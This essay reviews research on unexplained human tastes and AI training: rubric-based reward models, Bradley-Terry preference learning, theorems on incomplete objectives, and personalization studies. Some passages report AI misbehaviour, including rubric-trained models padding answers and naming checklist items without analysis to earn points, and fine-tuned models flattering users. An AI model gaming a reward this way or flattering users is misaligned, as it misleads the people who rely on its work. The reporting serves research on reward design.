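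Juries may favour qualities they can name because they expect to have to defend their choices. Spangher and colleagues also connect the pattern to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea that groups hold some norms jointly and change them too often for anyone to write them down. In support of this, gaps tended to be larger when more people contributed to each verdict, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. This correlation is modest and leaves most of the variation between tasks unexplained.

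A gap can also appear when researchers combine several groups. The researchers tried to predict which posts moderators would remove from four Reddit forums, including one about books and one for horror stories. A single articulated model fitted to all four forums scored 0.606, while separate models for each forum, using the same criteria, scored between 0.696 and 0.837. The moderators' standards could largely be put into words, but each forum gave the criteria different weights. Combining groups can't explain all the gaps, because splitting eight other tasks by genre, agency or subject didn't close theirs.

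### What the criteria missed

Two people read 50 texts per task that the full model had judged much better than the articulated model, and compared them with texts on which the two models were closer. They most often noticed clear writing, a twist, or something new in the idea or style. They could name these qualities but often found them hard to describe further.

Novelty is hard to judge with a checklist because it depends on what other people have written. The full model has seen thousands of other texts from the same field. To test whether this matters, the researchers gave the articulated model a crude memory of how the most similar earlier texts had fared. This closed 46% of the gap for citations and none of it for jokes.

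The researchers also had the judge write a 60-word description of each story without seeing its vote count, then trained a model on the descriptions and votes. This model scored 0.771, compared with 0.665 for the articulated model and 0.802 for a model trained on the stories themselves. The descriptions therefore closed 77% of the gap between the other two models. In a smaller version of the experiment, removing all praise and other evaluative language from the descriptions made almost no difference.

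So most of what attracted readers to a story would fit into 60 plain words about it. But the criteria failed to capture which of these stories readers would like. The man who falls for certain faces might likewise be able to describe each one without knowing what they have in common.

The criteria sometimes missed information that the judge could use to make predictions. When the researchers asked it, without the criteria, whether a paper would be highly cited, its answers scored 0.835. Adding those answers to the articulated model raised its score to 0.868, close to the full model's 0.884. The researchers don't count this as putting the preference into words, because a "yes" doesn't describe the preference and the judge might have remembered some of the papers. For stories, asking directly scored only 0.607, worse than using the criteria.

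### Picking a winner

A difference in AUC is hard to picture, so the researchers also had both models pick the best text from groups of texts, such as all the answers to one question, and measured how often each model picked one that people had chosen. Selection regret is the full model's success rate minus the articulated model's.

Regret was largest for citations, at 0.171, which means the full model would pick a winner in about 17 more of every 100 groups than the articulated model. When the two models chose different papers and one of them was right, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the articulated model. For stories, regret was 0.061 and the ratio was 1.5. The full model did better in 13 of the 16 tasks where the researchers could run this test.

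A small gap doesn't guarantee a small regret. On the mathematics site, accepted answers had a smaller gap than votes but a larger regret, about 0.07 compared with 0.01. When the candidates are nearly equal, missing a little of what people like is enough to change which one wins.

The researchers then had three other language models write stories, and used both predictors to rank the same pools of these stories along with some by people. On average, the full model's top story was at about the 70th percentile of the articulated model's ranking, while the articulated model's top story was at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's. In one pool of 22 stories about a necromancer, the articulated model's top story was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue. The full model's was a first-person account with no dialogue.

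The asymmetry makes sense because the full model captures most of what the criteria reward, while the articulated model misses what they leave out. The full model's top-ranked stories therefore tend to satisfy the criteria too, but the articulated model's have the omitted qualities only by luck. Nobody asked people which of the new stories they preferred, so this experiment can't show that the full model's top-ranked stories were better. It does suggest that training a model to satisfy the criteria might push its writing away from qualities the criteria omit.

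### Whose taste?

Because Spangher and colleagues group private taste with noise, the 57% is a share of the taste readers have in common. If Joan upvotes every story with a thunderstorm in it and nobody else on the forum cares about the weather, her votes will hardly affect the totals, so the full model can't learn her taste from those totals.

The gap doesn't measure brute likings either, since some reviewers, like Ebels-Duggan's student, probably have good reasons they can't state. Other verdicts in the dataset aren't likings. Researchers cite papers because they need the results, and an agency may respond to a comment because it fears a lawsuit.

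The size of the gap also depends on the judge. The researchers tried judges of several sizes from different developers and estimated that a perfect judge would add no more than 0.031 to the articulated model's score. Rewriting the instructions to suit each judge added at most 0.05, and that much only for conference papers. But their main judge was an open model with 31 billion parameters, well short of the strongest available in 2026. They also didn't ask experts in each field to write a rubric for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might think of criteria that an automatic search would miss.

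The full model was even smaller, with eight billion parameters. Its scores for stories kept rising as the researchers gave it more stories, so more data could widen the gap, though a better judge or rubric could narrow it.

They tested other explanations for the gaps one at a time, including poor criteria, weak judges and texts the model had seen before, and none fully explained them. Something else might still explain what is left, and they don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge.

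### Naming what a model has learned

Most of these verdicts came from readers, editors and reviewers. People who choose between two chatbot answers to help train a model may care about different qualities. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for a small set of readable features that could explain such choices in seven datasets. They left out questions with objectively correct answers.

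Movva and colleagues turn each answer in a pair into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A program called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe each difference using about four of 32 features. They then show a language model five pairs in which a feature is especially strong, and the model gives the feature a name, such as "uses emojis". They keep the name only if another model, using it to label new pairs, produces labels that broadly match the feature's values.

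The features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672. A reward model, which had to fit the choices but not explain them, reached 0.766. Movva and colleagues report that the features achieve 67% of the reward model's gain over chance. (Dividing one average gain by the other gives 65%, so the 67% is presumably an average of the shares for the individual datasets.)

That result looks similar to the one for stories, but it doesn't quite measure how much can be put into words, because the predictions use the features' numerical values rather than their names, and a short name rarely describes a feature completely. A judge that scored the answers using only the names would probably predict fewer of the choices. In the study of stories, by contrast, the judge used only the wording of each criterion.

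The names are still informative. On one site where users compare chatbots, answers that refused a request won much less often, while answers with headings and bold type won more often. Reddit users favoured informal language and jokes, but raters for two of the other datasets tended to dislike them. A single list of criteria for "what people like" would therefore be wrong for at least one of these groups. These are correlations, so we can't be sure that the headings themselves made people prefer an answer.

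In one dataset, some people wrote down why they chose an answer. Movva and colleagues asked a language model whether each of 5,000 explanations matched any of the four features that separated the two answers. The model found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random features absent from the pair.

So people often mention real differences between the answers, but those differences may not have decided the choice, as with the swapped photographs of faces.

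### A benchmark that points the other way

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) report that a model that reasons in words judges fiction better than one that simply gives a score. We might expect the reverse if words miss much of what people like. The researchers assembled 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres that included poetry, fiction and advertising. They removed texts with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length, so that the texts in each pair would differ mainly in creativity, style and emotional effect.

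Four standard reward models picked the better text 52.7% of the time, about as often as guessing would. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing picked the better text in 81.8% of the English pairs.

The second figure comes from only one model, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The two other reasoning reward models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Averaged over both languages, the three models were right about 65% of the time. The 52.7% is also questionable, because one of the four standard models was built to judge mathematics. The English scores given for that model are identical to another model's in seven of eight genres, which may be a copying error.

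Writing out reasons doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Ying and colleagues also tested 14 general-purpose language models as judges, without training them for the task. The models averaged 53.9%, and those designed to reason at length did no better than the rest. OpenAI's o3, for instance, scored 48.1% in English. So at least part of the successful reward model's advantage must have come from its training.

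Differences in training also help explain why these results differ from those of Spangher and colleagues. Their full model had learned from thousands of verdicts by the same community whose verdicts it then predicted. The standard reward models in the benchmark had learned from other people's choices, often about other kinds of text. Their poor performance doesn't mean they couldn't learn to do better from examples of the kind of preferences being tested.

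The benchmark's annotators also judged texts differently from Reddit users. They trained for eight hours on a written rubric, then scored each text from 0 to 3. A 2 meant that the text was competent but predictable, and a 3 required creativity and stylistic flair. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better. This process favours qualities that a rubric can express, and a model that reasons about originality and style has a good chance of finding them. Reddit users had no rubric and could upvote a story just because it made them laugh, whether or not anyone else agreed.

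The texts also differed, since language models wrote everything in the benchmark and people wrote nearly all the Reddit stories. Researchers could separate these explanations by training both kinds of reward model on the same readers' votes and testing them on new stories.

Even if the reasoning model won, its written reasons might not explain its success. It could write that a poem's imagery is fresh but choose the poem for its rhythm. Researchers could check by giving its comments on each poem to a second model, without the poems or the final choice, and seeing whether that model picked the same winners.

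## Do models trained on stated reasons give too little weight to unexplained likings?

A reward model that chooses a poem for its rhythm but comments only on its imagery can still make a good choice. But if a developer used only the comments to train a second model to write poems, that model would learn to produce fresh imagery, and the rhythm of its poems could get worse without anyone intending it.

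The worry that models give too little weight to unexplained likings combines three claims. The first is that people write down their reasoned values more than their bare likings, so training text contains too few of the likings. The second is that training with rubrics and constitutions rewards only what is written in them. The third is that models predict people will be more reasonable than they are. There is good evidence that training hard on an incomplete list can damage what the list omits, and that some models overestimate how sensibly people gamble and reason. It is still a conjecture that either effect makes models undervalue likings, and the first claim is mostly a guess.

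### What people write down

Joan could write several pages about prisons but only a sentence about rain. If most people are like her, their writing will contain far more about values they can argue for than about things they simply like.

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) suggest something similar about mistakes. Editors remove bad reasoning from books, news articles and blog posts, so models trained on these texts may learn a false picture of how people behave. The paper doesn't test this explanation, which applies less well to likings. An editor who corrected Joan's figures on reoffending would probably leave "I love the smell of rain" alone, because it isn't an error.

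People also publish a huge number of likings without reasons. A diner may give a restaurant five stars and write only that the noodles were lovely. A novelist can have a character throw open a window during a storm without ever explaining why. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public information from the internet among the models' training data, which presumably includes plenty of writing like this. Anthropic's web crawler doesn't open pages that need a password, so it will miss much of what people tell their friends, including many of their arguments about subjects such as prisons as well as their unexplained likings.

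One experiment comes close to measuring how well models learn human feelings from text. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used the words that people and three language models associate with a given word to predict separate ratings of how pleasant, exciting or controllable that word felt. The human associations predicted the ratings better every time. However, they also better predicted how concrete a word was, so the models' weakness wasn't limited to feelings. All three models were small, and the cause may be their later training rather than the text they were first trained on.

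Researchers could test the claim directly by asking people to keep a diary of everything they enjoyed for a month, then checking how much of it appeared in anything they had posted. Even if little did, models might still learn common likings well enough. Many people have written that they love the smell of rain, and a model doesn't need to read all of them to learn that it is popular. It would be easier for a model to miss a rarer liking, such as a taste for grapefruit pith.

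### How written principles enter training

Leading developers rely heavily on written principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, from January 2026, introduces a long document describing the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude. Claude uses the document to produce training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers, which Anthropic can use to train later versions. An earlier constitution listed separate principles. The new one also explains the reasons for them, because Anthropic hopes a model that understands the reasons will cope better with situations the document doesn't cover.

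Training on stated reasons suits values that rest on reasons better than it suits brute likings. A model that knows why honesty matters may be able to work out what honesty requires in a new case. Joan has no reason for loving rain that would help a model work out whether she also likes fog. But a written principle can protect a liking without describing it. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as adults who can decide what is good for them, and a model that did so would help Joan argue for keeping her yard unpaved without first asking what is good about the smell.

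OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which covers personality and style as well as matters such as honesty (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, models should follow both the Spec and developers' and users' instructions. So a user who wants shorter sentences can ask for them without explaining why.

In August 2025, OpenAI described a study that asked the public for reasons as well as choices. Participants ranked four answers to a question, explained their rankings, scored some ready-made criteria and wrote their own. OpenAI turned the results into proposed changes to the Model Spec. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) built rubrics from the criteria of about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. Participants had rated how much each criterion mattered, from −10 (something an answer should avoid) to 10.

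Some people did write that they liked something without saying why. Before building the rubrics, Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove criteria that were unusable, such as "I like this", or too subjective to apply. This was sensible, since "I like this" doesn't help in scoring a different answer. But it means that a rubric can leave out a liking even when someone has described it to the developer in writing.

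In a follow-up with new answers, individual participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the rubric a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed with the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. The first figure is lower partly because participants disagreed with each other, and no single score can match all of them. Hitzig and colleagues also point out that people differ in how well they can articulate what they want. The study can't separate these causes. Its questions were also about contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the economy, where people usually have reasons for their views.

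These companies still train their models on human choices that come without reasons, as well as on written rubrics and constitutions. Anthropic's system card mentions crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", which presumably means picking the better of several answers. But Anthropic doesn't say how much these choices count, and if they count for little, the models may still give too little weight to likings that people can't explain.

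### What a rubric can miss

In *Writer-R1* (2026), a project to train models for open-ended writing, a language model scores a text on each item in a rubric. A program then adds up the scores and divides by the highest possible total to get the reward. Suppose a story gets 4 out of 5 for its plot, 3 out of 5 for its dialogue and 8 out of 10 for its imagery. Its reward is 15/20, or 0.75. This rubric has no item for rhythm, so improving the story's rhythm changes the reward only if it affects one of the other scores.

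Adding an item for rhythm might not be enough. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (January 2026), three readers used a rubric to score essays in Korean. The reliability of their combined scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.821 for the total but only 0.405 for creativity and 0.231 for natural phrasing. Language models' essays beat the students' by 18.35 points on average, and two formal criteria accounted for 44.7% of that gap. A model trained on such totals could learn a great deal about form from consistent scores but get only a very noisy signal about natural Korean.

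A bad rubric can be worse than none. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares ways of judging answers on three general tests of reward models. A general-purpose model scored 87.0 on average without a rubric, and the best rubric method scored 87.2. When the judge wrote its own rubrics, the score fell to 78.5, apparently because the criteria replaced a sound overall impression. Something similar may have happened to Wilson's students who wrote about the Monet but chose the cat poster.

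A purpose-built reward model that gives only a number scored highest, at 90.3. This is weak evidence about taste, because the model was specially trained to judge safety and had a large lead there. On questions that tested how precisely an answer followed instructions, the best rubric method beat it 81.9 to 64.1.

### Paving the yard

Omitting something a person cares about from a list may do no harm if training leaves that thing unchanged. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when the omission will do harm, using an imagined case in which a person cares about several things and a machine pursues only some of them.

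Suppose Joan's landlord has ten square metres of yard to divide between paving for bicycles, *a*, and bare earth, *t*. Tenants have asked for bicycle space, but nobody has mentioned liking the smell of wet earth. The yard's true value to the tenants is √a + √t, so the first square metre of either is worth more than the tenth. The yard starts out as mostly bare earth.

| Paving, *a* | Earth, *t* | True value, √a + √t |
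|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Maximizing *a* improves the yard until the landlord has paved half of it. After that, each square metre of earth he removes is worth more than the paving that replaces it, and by the end the tenants are worse off than when he started. If he counted only bicycle spaces, he would see steady progress throughout.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if such a machine settles on a final state, everything it ignores will be at its lowest possible level. If any earth were left, the machine could improve its score by paving some of it. The proof assumes that more of anything uses up some limited resource, and that more of each listed thing always raises the machine's score.

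This alone doesn't make the final state bad. If a square metre of earth were always worth as much as a square metre of paving, the landlord could pave everything and the tenants would lose nothing. The main theorem therefore also requires that, for any level of value, the possible arrangements at least that good form a closed and bounded set, which mathematicians call compact. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns like those in the table, where each extra unit of a thing is worth less relative to what it uses up, are one way to meet this condition, given further assumptions about how values and resource use add up.

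The theorem also requires that at least one ignored thing can keep getting worse without limit, as noise or pollution might. Under both conditions, a machine that pursues a fixed, incomplete goal as far as possible will eventually make things worse than any level we name. The landlord's yard doesn't meet the second condition. It never gets worse than 3.16, because there can't be less than no earth.

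The theorem applies whether or not anyone can justify *t*, so it would also apply if the tenants had good reasons for wanting earth and forgot to mention them. A brute liking is at greater risk only if people are more likely to leave it off the list than one they can justify, because nobody asked, they thought it needed a justification, or they couldn't describe it.

It is also unclear how often real training meets these conditions. NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, published a short assessment, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), that mentions a concern about how well the results apply to real settings. Qualities of a text don't always compete the way paving and earth compete for space, since a joke can be both accurate and funny, but they do compete when they take up a reader's time. Training can also stop before the score reaches its maximum.

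### What happens to unlisted qualities

Experiments with language models give mixed results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that the appropriateness of models' answers fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue after training that added up points from a rubric. The models had learned to add material because the rubrics gave points for it. In medicine, they could earn some of these points by naming an item on the checklist without analysing it.

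In writing, though, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the models may have worked the extra material into the text instead of tacking it on. We might expect unexplained likings to matter most in writing, so this result counts against a simple version of the worry. But appropriateness isn't the same as enjoyment, since an appropriate story can still be dull.

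Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write 1,000-word stories to the taste of an expert, played by a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. A weaker model graded most of the stories. At first, training against this grader also raised the scores the expert gave, but within a few hundred steps the expert's scores began to fall.

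Giving the grader a rubric and rewriting it during training achieved at most 35% of the improvement that the expert's own scores could produce. When Ye and Benton instead trained the grader on the expert's full judgments, which included written reasoning, it achieved 80% or more. Graders that learned only from the expert's scores did much worse. So the problem was compressing the expert's taste into a rubric, and reasons helped when the grader could learn from many of them. Because the expert was a language model, the experiment doesn't show how much of a human reader's taste a rubric would lose.

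The theorem and these experiments together support the claim that training a model hard on an incomplete list can damage what the list leaves out. They don't show that this has happened to people's likings in commercial models, since their developers also use human choices and revise their principles.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revising a list can help. In their model, the person regularly checks what the machine has done and either changes its goal or switches it off. When the yard has one square metre of paving, extra paving is worth more than extra earth, so the landlord should pursue paving until the two areas are equal. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources or move faster than people can react.

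Somebody also has to notice that the earth matters. Joan might not be able to describe what she is losing, but she could still tell the builders to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a machine that leaves everything unlisted as it found it. That would save the earth without anyone having to mention it, but they admit that such a machine is hard to build because it must avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

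### Do models think people are too sensible?

The best-known evidence that models overestimate people's rationality comes from choices between gambles. A 40% chance of £10 is worth £4 on average, so someone who cares only about the average should prefer a certain £5. Liu and colleagues asked language models to predict what a person would choose in 9,831 choices between gambles, taken from an experiment with people. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average value, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices.

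These results come from models released by 2024 and don't describe current systems. Even in those models, the effect depended on the instructions. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, its predictions correlated with the rule at only 0.28. They didn't match people's choices especially well either, and another model, GPT-4 Turbo, sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, and these predictions were closer to what people had done.

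In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) later tested "digital twins", which are language models that answer questions as a particular person would. They gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking and economic choices. They then compared the twins with the real people on 164 outcomes across 19 preregistered studies. These outcomes ranged from whether someone would share a news article to which of two rooms they preferred.

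The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was 0.197. By another measure, the twins were 75% accurate, compared with 63% for random answers. Twins given only 14 facts, such as age, income and religion, did about as well as those given all 500 answers, and the extra detail mainly helped to tell people apart.

Peng and colleagues suggest thinking of the twins as "hyper-rational" versions of people, with knowledge of almost everything. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly and to make more rational decisions than their human counterparts. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release about the version of the paper in *Science Advances*, lists hyper-rationality as one of five distortions, along with stereotyping and optimism about people and technology.

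The low correlation alone doesn't show that the twins were too rational. A conventional statistical program never reached 0.29, even when trained on up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict. So the 500 earlier answers may have lacked much of the information needed for the prediction, such as where the woman who loves the harbour painting learned to sail.

Zhang and Ma, whose study first appeared in January 2026, tested the twins' rationality more directly. They used the same panel of Americans, so their evidence isn't entirely independent. They looked for 16 effects that appear when people reason badly or inconsistently. Most models reproduced between five and seven. The exception was DeepSeek V4-Flash, which reproduced 11, so a model needn't be as rational as the others were. But newer models aren't all more humanlike, since Gemma 4 reproduced only five. In one task,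 the best strategy was always to bet on the likelier outcome, and every model did this, compared with only 30% of people.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a more complicated pattern. One of their questions, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, has two versions. In the first, you receive $1,000, then choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000, then choose between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both versions, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

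On questions like this, which Bini and colleagues call preference questions, larger and more advanced models tended to answer more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six questions, and the later Claude 3 Opus gave it to four. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, larger and more advanced models tended to answer less like people. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly.

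Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback may have made the models' preferences more human. If so, people's choices can teach a model attitudes that nobody could justify. Another possibility is that larger models remember more about these famous questions and how people answer them. The models are also old, because the researchers chose from those available when they began the study in 2023.

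Several studies support the claim that models can overestimate how rationally people gamble and reason. This pattern doesn't hold for every model or every kind of question, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### From gambles to tastes

A model that predicts people will gamble more rationally than they do may still predict their tastes correctly. The rule about average value covers only how to get more money, given that people want it. No similar rule determines whether the stranger ought to like coffee ice cream. A model could correctly predict that he loves coffee and be wrong only about how carefully he compares prices. The preference questions that Bini and colleagues used don't test this, because they were about risk and waiting, not about what people enjoy.

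Overestimating people's rationality could even make a model give likings too *much* weight. If the stranger picks up a tub of vanilla by mistake, a model that treats his choice as rational will infer that he likes vanilla. Liu and colleagues also tested this kind of inference, asking models to work out what people wanted from what they chose. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those people made from the same choices. In this respect it was no worse than people, who also assume that others mostly choose rationally.

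A model might also wrongly assume that people like what is respectable or prudent to like. It might predict that the man with the sentimental songs would rather hear Beethoven, or that Joan would keep her window shut to save on heating. Peng and colleagues found some signs of this. The twins matched people less well on questions with a socially desirable answer, and seemed more likely than people to give that answer. The twins also did worse on questions that called for a positive or negative judgment, and their ratings of how creative ideas were did not correlate significantly with those of their human counterparts.

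However, the twins did about as well on the 123 outcomes that measured preferences as on the others. Many of those preferences were probably ones that people could give reasons for, so the comparison doesn't isolate brute likings. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. If the same is true of tastes, a twin of the man who eats grapefruit pith might predict that he would decline it, because most people would.

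A fairer test would compare a brute liking with a reasoned value of the same strength. Researchers could find pairs of tenants who would be equally upset if their landlord paved the yard, one because she loves the smell of wet earth and the other because he expects his flat to flood. They could show a model what each tenant wrote and ask it to rate how upset each would be. If the model repeatedly gave lower ratings to tenants who wrote only something like "I like how it smells", it would be underestimating their liking. Researchers could run the test before and after training the model with a rubric to see whether the rubric caused the underestimate.

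## Can a system learn a taste from comparisons and examples?

Comparisons suit brute likings because the person only has to choose. A tenant who can write only "I like how it smells" could still look at two plans for the yard and point to the one she prefers. A man who falls for certain faces can't describe them to a matchmaker, but he can go through photographs two at a time and pick the face he likes more.

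The usual way to train AI systems on such choices is with a reward model, a method that comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) by Paul Christiano and colleagues.

### One score for everyone

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option gets a score, r, and the chance that someone prefers A to B depends on the difference between the two scores:

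1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit people's choices as closely as possible.

Suppose 100 customers choose between coffee and vanilla ice cream, and 70 choose coffee. The scores fit these choices best when coffee leads by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. A system that maximizes the score will serve coffee to everyone, including the 30 who like vanilla. The lead would also be about 0.85 if all 100 customers were undecided and each picked coffee seven times out of ten, so the scores don't show whether 30 customers consistently prefer vanilla or all 100 are undecided.

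*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when a reward model pools people with different tastes, and every pair of options is equally likely to come up, the model ranks the options by the average share of comparisons each one wins. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which can give odd results.

Suppose the shop adds pistachio and rum-and-raisin. Everyone prefers vanilla to both, the 70 still like coffee best, and the 30 like coffee least. Coffee wins 70% of its comparisons with each of the other flavours, so it averages 70%. Vanilla wins 30% against coffee but 100% against each of the new flavours, so it averages about 77%. The system now serves vanilla to everyone, although nobody has changed their mind and 70 of the 100 would rather have coffee.

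Comparisons also leave out how much people care. The 30 who chose vanilla might be mildly fond of it or unable to stand coffee, and the count would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poor students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which makes little difference to most customers but could seriously hurt the poorer ones. The researchers prove that no method can always recover people's average benefit from comparisons like these, however many it has.

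### Learning how much tastes vary

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to learn a range of scores for each option instead of one. In one version, the model learns an average score, μ, and a spread, σ, for each option. The chance that someone prefers A to B is then

Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below x. If people disagree about coffee, its average score alone will predict their choices badly, and the model can fit them better by widening coffee's spread. It needs comparisons among many options to do this. A single split of 70 to 30 fits a small lead with little spread as well as a large lead with a lot.

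The researchers tested the idea on choices between chatbot answers. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of the data and the less harmful one in the other half. The model's training data didn't show which half a choice came from. When the model trained on either half alone, the answers accounted for at least 77% of the variation in scores, but with the halves combined they accounted for only 53%. So the method detected that the choices depended on something missing from the data.

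The researchers then ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each answer's range, which penalizes answers that some people would strongly object to. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for one version of this cautious method. On ordinary prompts, the cautious method picked the more helpful answer slightly less often, 66.2% of the time compared with 68.2%.

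Caution makes sense when the disagreement is about safety. At an ice-cream counter, a cautious system would favour whichever flavour nobody hates, and people who love coffee ice cream would never get any. A system that knows people disagree about coffee would do better to find out what each customer likes.

### Learning one person's taste

Training a separate reward model for each person usually takes far more choices than anyone would agree to make. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) reduce the number needed by assuming that people's tastes combine the same few ways of scoring an answer, with different weights. They first learn these ways of scoring from many people's choices. For a new person, they then only have to learn the weights.

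Suppose the ingredients for ice cream are bitterness and creaminess. Coffee scores 2 for bitterness and 1 for creaminess, and vanilla scores 0 and 2. The stranger at the counter gives bitterness a weight of 1 and creaminess a weight of 0.5, so his total is 2.5 for coffee and 1 for vanilla. By the Bradley-Terry formula, he will choose coffee about 82% of the time. The customer behind him gives creaminess the same weight but dislikes bitterness and gives it a weight of −1. Her totals are −1.5 for coffee and 1 for vanilla, so she will choose coffee about 8% of the time. The system could also predict what each of them would think of a flavour they had never tried. Nobody has to name the ingredients, which is useful when people can't explain why they like something.

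The method needs fewer questions because it picks the pairs for which its current estimate is least certain. In one test, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues then tried it on 28 volunteers, who each made 15 choices to train the system and 15 more to test it. The volunteers preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's usual answers 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. But some of that preference may not have come from individual taste. If nearly all the volunteers liked longer answers, for instance, a system could have done well by giving everyone longer answers.

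In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part, then removed the personal part to see whether predictions got worse. In one dataset, 200 people had made a median of 225 choices each between chatbot answers. The shared part predicted new choices about three percentage points better than a general reward model, which was right 64% of the time. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. For people new to the system, learning from 5, 10, 25 or 50 of their own choices never beat using the shared part alone, and with five choices the predictions were about 1.2 points worse.

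The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. For 60 invented users with conflicting tastes, a single shared taste predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own weights predicted 91%. Eldagla and colleagues accept that real people may have weaker tastes, or tastes of a different form, that their method would miss.

They also found a mistake in the published code for *LoRe* (2025), a similar method that learns a new user's weights from a few examples. The code stored the chosen answer as ordinary text but put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected one, so a model could pick the right answer by checking for brackets. Correcting this lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

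Other studies also find that personal data adds little. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier for the PRISM dataset. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred models fine-tuned (trained further) on the old ratings to one given a written profile of the user. But a model tuned on the individual's ratings did only marginally better than one tuned on everyone's. The fine-tuned models also flattered users more and did more to form a relationship with them, which people may enjoy at first and regret later.

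Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the original ratings of 1,396 PRISM participants. Personal information improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's taste improved them by 1.11 points. People did differ consistently in some tastes, especially in whether they preferred longer or shorter answers, but a typical participant had held only six conversations, too few to estimate those tastes well.

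PRISM is also poorly suited to studying brute likings. Many of its conversations were about values or controversial subjects, and people usually have reasons for their views on these. The researchers also told the models to keep their answers under 50 words, which left little room for a distinctive style.

Personalization has also brought only modest gains with pictures, although private taste should have more scope there. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) reports that a personalized model predicted which of two images a user would prefer 66.3% of the time, against 64.3% for a strong general model. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) reports about 90% accuracy after 100 choices, but its users were simulated, and their choices exactly followed the kind of weighted sum that the method fits. Real people are harder to predict, partly because what they like about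 a picture may not be in it, as with the woman and her harbour painting.

### Choosing or describing

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether people's descriptions of their tastes predict their choices as well as their earlier choices do. The 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and then made 13 similar choices. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of the later choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the written instructions. Two earlier choices were enough for it to predict as well as it did from the instructions.

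The advantage was small and varied between people. About half were easier to predict from their choices, a quarter from their instructions, and the rest equally easy from both. People were also poor at judging which would work better for them. When Ellis and Huang had an AI write the instructions, they predicted people's choices about as well as the choices did, so the information could be put into words, but people had trouble doing it. However, lotteries aren't matters of taste, and a dislike of risk is easier to explain than a liking for a face.

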